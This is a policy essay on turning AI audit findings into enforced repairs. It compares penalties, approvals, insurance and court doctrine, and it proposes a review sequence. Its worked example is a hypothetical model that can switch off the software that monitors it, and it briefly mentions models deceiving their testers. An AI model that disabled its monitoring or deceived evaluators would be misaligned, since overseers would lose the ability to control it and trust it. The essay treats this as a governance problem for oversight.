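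Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Gujarat had numerical limits and standard equipment, so two competent people who sampled the same chimney should have got similar results. Two competent AI assessors could honestly disagree about the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic. Paying them to agree with a back-checker might make them converge on the most common estimate, whether or not it was right.

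A second assessor could already do a narrower check by sending the same dangerous questions to the public chatbot and the business version. This would show within hours whether the virus filter was running on both. Back-checks like this would suit compliance audits better than adequacy assessments.

Plants also knew roughly how to reduce their pollution. They could install a filter or scrubber, or treat their wastewater better. An AI developer can likewise add a filter that its model lacks, but it may not know how to stop the model from deceiving its testers. Then an accurate report and a severe penalty might lead the developer to delay or withdraw the model, or to spend more on research, but they could not guarantee a fix.

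## Ways to attach a duty to act, compared

In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution at the plants that the regulator was already likely to punish, and did little at the others. A legislature writing an AI audit law therefore has to decide what happens to a company that leaves a finding unfixed, and it has six main options.

| Arrangement | Who decides | How soon it takes effect | Cost if the auditor is wrong | Closest case above |
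|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company | About a month after the report, if customers or investors react at all | Undeserved bad publicity | Company accounts: useful warnings for investors, but some weaknesses stayed open for up to ten years |
| Comply or explain | The company, which must give reasons | One month under the Digital Services Act | Time spent writing a refusal | X: easy repairs, few expensive ones |
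| Delayed publication of unfixed findings | A regulator judges whether the fix is good enough | 12 months for American audit firms | Little, if the company can rebut the finding in time | Inspections of audit firms |
| Corrective order | An official | From a day (Boeing) to never (Silicon Valley Bank) | An unnecessary repair, unless an appeal succeeds | The FAA's airworthiness directives |
| Approval before release | An official | At once, because the company can't sell without it | Lost sales for every week of delay | Boeing's production cap and the MAX-7 redesign |
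| Liability or compulsory insurance | Courts after the harm, insurers before it | Years in court; at the next renewal for an insurer | Legal fees or a higher premium | Breast implants: damages more than a decade late |

Publication and comply or explain both let a developer decline to act on a finding, which limits the harm when the auditor is wrong but also makes correct findings easy to ignore. Delayed publication adds a deadline and someone to judge the repair. It would suit findings that malicious users could exploit, because the public learns of the gap only if the developer fails to close it. But there is little evidence that it works. Congress wrote such a rule for audit firms, and the evidence above does not establish that the rule led them to make better repairs.

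Orders and approvals are better supported, as long as officials use them. The FAA ordered inspections the day after the door plug blew out, but the Federal Reserve spent seven months drafting an agreement that it never delivered to Silicon Valley Bank. Approval depends less on officials acting quickly, because the company loses money while it waits, as Boeing did under its production cap.

Liability doesn't need a regulator. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, argues that liability rises automatically with the risk and lets AI companies choose the safeguard. This is an advantage over an order to install one particular fix, because the companies often know the cheapest way to reduce a risk. But liability is slow. French courts were still hearing arguments about damages for PIP's implants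 13 years after the fraud came to light.

### One finding under three designs

In a hypothetical example, an assessor finds that a developer's next model can switch off the software that monitors it. Retraining the model would delay its release, at a cost of $200 million. If the developer releases it anyway, the published finding will cost the developer $30 million in lost business. As in the earlier condition for fixing a finding, the developer retrains the model only if refusing would cost more than retraining.

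| Design | Expected cost of refusing | Developer's choice | Expected cost if the probability halves | Developer's choice then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication alone | $30 million | Leaves it | $15 million | Leaves it |
| Publication, plus a 50% chance of a $1 million daily penalty for a year | $30 million + $182.5 million = $212.5 million | Fixes it | $121.25 million | Leaves it |
| Publication, plus a 20% chance of a 60-day halt costing $20 million a day | $30 million + $240 million = $270 million | Fixes it | $150 million | Leaves it |

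The first row shows the loss from publicity first as certain, then as a 50% chance. In the other two rows, only the chance of the sanction is halved, which reverses both decisions. A 50% chance of the penalty is only just enough, since the developer retrains the model only if it sees a chance of at least 47%. For the halt, a chance of about 14% is enough. A legislature can set the size of a sanction by statute, but its probability depends on the enforcer's staff, evidence and willingness to act.

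The penalty is also weaker than it looks, because the calculation assumes the violation lasts a year. Major releases are usually 110 days apart, and if the developer replaces the model with a fixed one after that time, the penalty stops at $110 million. A 50% chance of paying that gives an expected cost of $55 million, or $85 million with the publicity included. The developer therefore releases the flawed model and pays the penalty if it is imposed. A 60-day halt still costs the full $1.2 billion if officials impose it within the first 50 days.

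Stronger sanctions also make mistakes more expensive. If the monitoring software was sound, publication needlessly costs the developer $30 million, retraining costs $200 million, and a halt costs $1.2 billion.

### What happens when the regulator is late

If the developer needed approval before release, and officials withheld it until the developer retrained the model, refusing to retrain would save nothing. Not every proposal for government evaluation gives officials this power.

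*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Letting developers sell their models when the agency is late also gives them little reason to want it well staffed, whereas a developer that had to wait for approval might well lobby for the agency's budget.

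Other proposals from the same month went further. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, compares them. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that became the FRONTIER Act, would have let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic proposed letting the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. That seems stronger than the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, under which the department would have to petition a court.

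State legislators have been wary of stopping models at all. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the governor vetoed the bill in 2024 and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement. Legislators in California and New York also removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before the governors signed them. Most of these choices came before the events of 2026, which made Congress more interested in blocking dangerous models.

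### Delays that a company promises in advance

A developer can also commit in advance to delay certain actions if it fails a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company could list these actions before the review, such as training a model, using it internally, releasing it to the public or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). It would also name the key areas where it has to comply before going ahead, such as the process for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

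Homewood and colleagues' "more ambitious" option covers a few key areas, and their "comprehensive" option covers a broader set. Even the comprehensive option doesn't make the company wait until it complies everywhere. They think requiring that wait would create the greatest incentive to fix every finding, but would leave the company very little flexibility and could turn employees against the reviews.

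Making the list beforehand is a good idea, since it's easier to promise a delay before anyone knows which launch it would affect. But the company would choose the key areas itself and could count only the findings it agrees with. In the invented example, the developer could disagree with the assessor and release the model without breaking its promise.

Timing is also a problem. Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for both of the more demanding options. An annual review would cover about three models that customers were already using. They note that a review before each release would come when it mattered most, but expect companies to resist it because it could delay the launch. The reviews they propose are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the result can change the policy.

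### The case against compulsory repair

Assessors will sometimes be wrong, so a law that forces companies to obey them will waste some money. How often they can be wrong before the law does more harm than good depends on the stakes. Suppose the reported flaw in the monitoring software, if real, adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from a real flaw is then $500 million, so spending $200 million to remove it is worthwhile for society if the finding has more than a 40% chance of being right.

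So the law can tolerate fallible assessors, but someone must be able to reject their weaker findings. An official could hear the developer's side and pay for a second test. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could already order an ad hoc assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary ordered these assessments at random, they would be close to the back-checks in Gujarat.

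It is also possible that nobody will know how to fix a problem that an audit finds. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development. An order to fix a problem that researchers don't understand would be pointless, but an official can restrict a model without knowing how to repair it. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could apply only to certain customers, uses or channels of access, so the Secretary could allow a model to answer questions while forbidding it to operate other software. The developer could fairly complain that it was losing sales through no fault of its own, but without such restrictions, a danger with no known remedy would be treated more lightly than one the developer could easily fix.

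Compulsory repair could also make developers and auditors less candid. If each finding might cost $200 million, a developer has a strong reason to limit what auditors see, and auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to soften what they write. Companies that admitted weak controls generally fared worse after restating their accounts, which suggests that this worry is realistic. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

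Developers can also point to a real security risk to justify restricting access. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to get into Capital One's banking data. Reading rooms, background checks and a log of every file the reviewer opens would reduce this risk without keeping evidence from the reviewer.

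The Gujarat trial is the best evidence against the worry about honesty. Auditors there reported far more violations under the reformed system, even though the regulator could close a plant because of bad readings. Auditors can therefore report candidly despite heavy sanctions, at least where the company doesn't choose or pay them and someone repeats part of their work. A law that lets developers hire their own auditors would have to rely on weaker protections, such as a statutory right of access, leniency for problems that a company reports promptly, and a larger penalty for concealing a flaw than for having one.

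### What a private assessor may decide

The simplest duty to act would make an IVO's recommendation binding as soon as the IVO wrote it. In the United States, a court might well strike that down under the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids the federal government to give governmental power to a private body without supervising its use.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), Congress had based minimum wages and maximum hours for miners on agreements between the largest producers and mine workers in each district. The Supreme Court objected that this let businesses regulate their competitors and held that it violated the smaller producers' right to due process. Congress then limited boards of producers to proposing minimum prices, which a federal commission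 could approve, reject or change. The court accepted this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

A 2025 case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, made the official's part easier. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service, and a private nonprofit prepares the estimates used to set their contributions. Challengers said the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped the estimates. The court said the arrangement was lawful as long as the nonprofit's proposals took effect only after the agency approved them, even if the agency always did.

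Lower courts disagree about private bodies that enforce rules as well as propose them. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, can investigate people in the sport, fine them and sue them. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this enforcement power unconstitutional in June 2026. The Federal Trade Commission could overturn a penalty, but normally only after it had taken effect. The Sixth Circuit thought the commission's review was enough for the law to survive, and that the commission could tighten its supervision by writing new rules. Both sides had asked the Supreme Court to step in, but it had not decided whether to do so when the Congressional Research Service wrote in September.

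An IVO that could order a developer to retrain its model would closely resemble the horseracing authority, as would an American version of the European bodies that can suspend an implant maker's certificate. If the IVO instead recommended the retraining and the Under Secretary ordered it, the IVO would resemble the coal boards in the second case. The Under Secretary's order therefore answers most of the constitutional objection, even if she agrees with the IVO nearly every time. An IVO also doesn't compete with the developer, which removes much of the court's concern in 1936, though a developer might raise that concern again if its IVO also worked for a rival.

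A court could still strike down an order on ordinary legal grounds if an official signed it without reading it. Under the July bill, for example, a court could set aside a final emergency order that was arbitrary or capricious. The doctrine restrains only the federal government, so Illinois would have to check its own constitution before making an auditor's recommendations binding. A company can still agree by contract to obey a private body, as the clothing brands did in Bangladesh.

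### Insurers in place of hired assessors

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes taking the job away from IVOs altogether. Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave lenient ratings before the 2008 financial crisis because securities issuers chose and paid them. The usual remedy is for the government to revoke a lenient assessor's licence, but Weil argues that a government able to second-guess assessors' technical judgements would hardly need to outsource the work.

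His alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to judge the risk accurately, because they would pay the claims if they underestimated it and lose the client if they overestimated it. They could hire the same specialists as an IVO, keep checking on the developer throughout the policy, and make cover conditional on a repair. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. In one precedent, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for the buildings that burned down.

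Compulsory insurance would create a duty to act without anyone having to issue a corrective order. A developer that couldn't get cover couldn't legally operate, so an insurer's demand for a repair would carry much the same threat as a refusal of approval. The insurance would also cover harms too large for the developer to pay for alone, up to the policy's limit.

Premiums don't reflect harm above that limit. Suppose the developer in the invented example has a $10 billion policy. The flaw's 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster amounts to $500 million in expected harm to society, but only $5 million in expected costs to the insurer, which never pays more than $10 billion. A $5 million increase in the premium wouldn't persuade the developer to spend $200 million fixing the flaw.

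Weil concedes that for such risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, but argues that the same precautions often prevent both large and small accidents. If the flaw also carried a 5% chance of a $4 billion accident, the insurer would expect to pay another $200 million in claims. The higher premium and the publicity would together make retraining the cheaper choice. This argument is convincing for weak security or poor containment, which also cause ordinary accidents, but less so for a virus filter, which might prevent nothing for years and then prevent a pandemic.

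For the remaining risk, Weil suggests several additions:

- insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones;
- every frontier developer would pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do;
- the government would share extreme losses, as it does for terrorism;
- courts would award punitive damages after near misses.

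AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as a further source of money. Regulators could require developers to issue these bonds. Investors would put up collateral in advance and receive regular payments in return for the risk of losing it. All of this would increase the amount at stake, but no pool of money is likely to cover a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, which Weil says cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He accepts that public oversight would still have to deal with such risks.

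Insurers may also be worse at demanding repairs than the theory suggests. A more hopeful account published by the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance company, points to the safety training and driver monitoring that car insurers use to control their losses. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of checking that insurers would have needed to reduce risk as well as price it. AI insurers similarly can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. A statute could give them access to frontier developers, but they would then need much the same audit as everyone else.

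### A minimum sequence

A law could turn a finding into a repair with six steps. The time limits are illustrative.

1. The assessor sends its full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, without redactions.
2. Within 14 days, the developer accepts each recommendation and sets a date for the repair, or refuses it.
3. A refusal gives reasons and evidence, including the cost of the fix, and offers any alternative. The assessor comments within seven days.
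4. Within another 30 days, an official orders the recommended fix, orders a different one or accepts the refusal, and publishes the reasons as far as security allows. The developer can appeal.
5. Someone other than the developer tests the repair, and tests it again after the next major update. The finding stays open until the repair passes.
6. If the assessor calls a finding serious, the official decides within three days whether to restrict the model while the other steps continue.

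The July FRONTIER Act already has the simultaneous report and the 14-day and seven-day limits. It lacks the duty to give reasons, the official's decision and any requirement that someone confirm the repair. Publishing the repair dates, as the Bangladesh Accord did, would help too.

If the official misses her deadline, the law could make the recommendation binding automatically, but the private assessor would then have decided the matter alone, which the nondelegation cases warn against. Treating silence as acceptance of the refusal would reward developers for overwhelming the office. A safer default is to keep the finding open, report the delay to Congress and let a court order the official to decide. The regulator could also publish the unfixed finding if doing so wouldn't help attackers.

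The interim restriction should be narrower than a halt, and officials should be able to use it before a catastrophe is imminent. In the invented example, officials might let the developer release the model to its existing business customers but not to new ones. The FAA similarly let Boeing keep building planes but barred it from increasing monthly production.

Even a mild restriction puts pressure on a developer with a good case. If the restriction cost $2 million a day for the 51 days of the process, contesting the finding would cost $102 million. The developer would then fight a $200 million repair only if it thought its chance of winning was above 51%. That would discourage frivolous refusals, but also some reasonable ones. Officials should therefore reserve restrictions for findings where waiting seven weeks could do real harm.

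The July bill's rules for emergency orders would be a decent model for protecting developers. A developer can ask for a hearing within ten days and must get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, and the order must state the conditions for lifting it, whereas the FAA never gave Boeing numerical conditions. Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape the order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

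### The staff and evidence it would need

The workload could be fairly small. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each received two reports a year with eight recommendations apiece, the office would handle 80 recommendations. If developers refused a quarter of them, and each refusal took four specialists three weeks, the refusals would take 240 weeks of work. Testing the repairs made under the other 60 might take two people a week each, adding 120 weeks. At 45 working weeks a year, the office would need eight specialists, plus lawyers, security staff and people to test the repairs it had ordered. These figures are invented, but even if they are too low by a factor of five, the office would be small by government standards.

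Hiring the specialists would be harder than paying for their office space. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the earlier discussion draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale. The July bill dropped both provisions. On normal civil service pay, the office would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can judge whether a developer's refusal to act is justified.

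Those people would need more than the assessor's report. Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four kinds: structural, such as organization charts and board minutes; procedural, such as internal reports and approval emails; operational, such as staff interviews; and technical, such as system logs and tests of the live model. Structural and procedural evidence can establish that a developer approved a repair. Someone has to run the retrained model, give it the chance to switch off its monitoring software, and check the logs to confirm that it no longer does.
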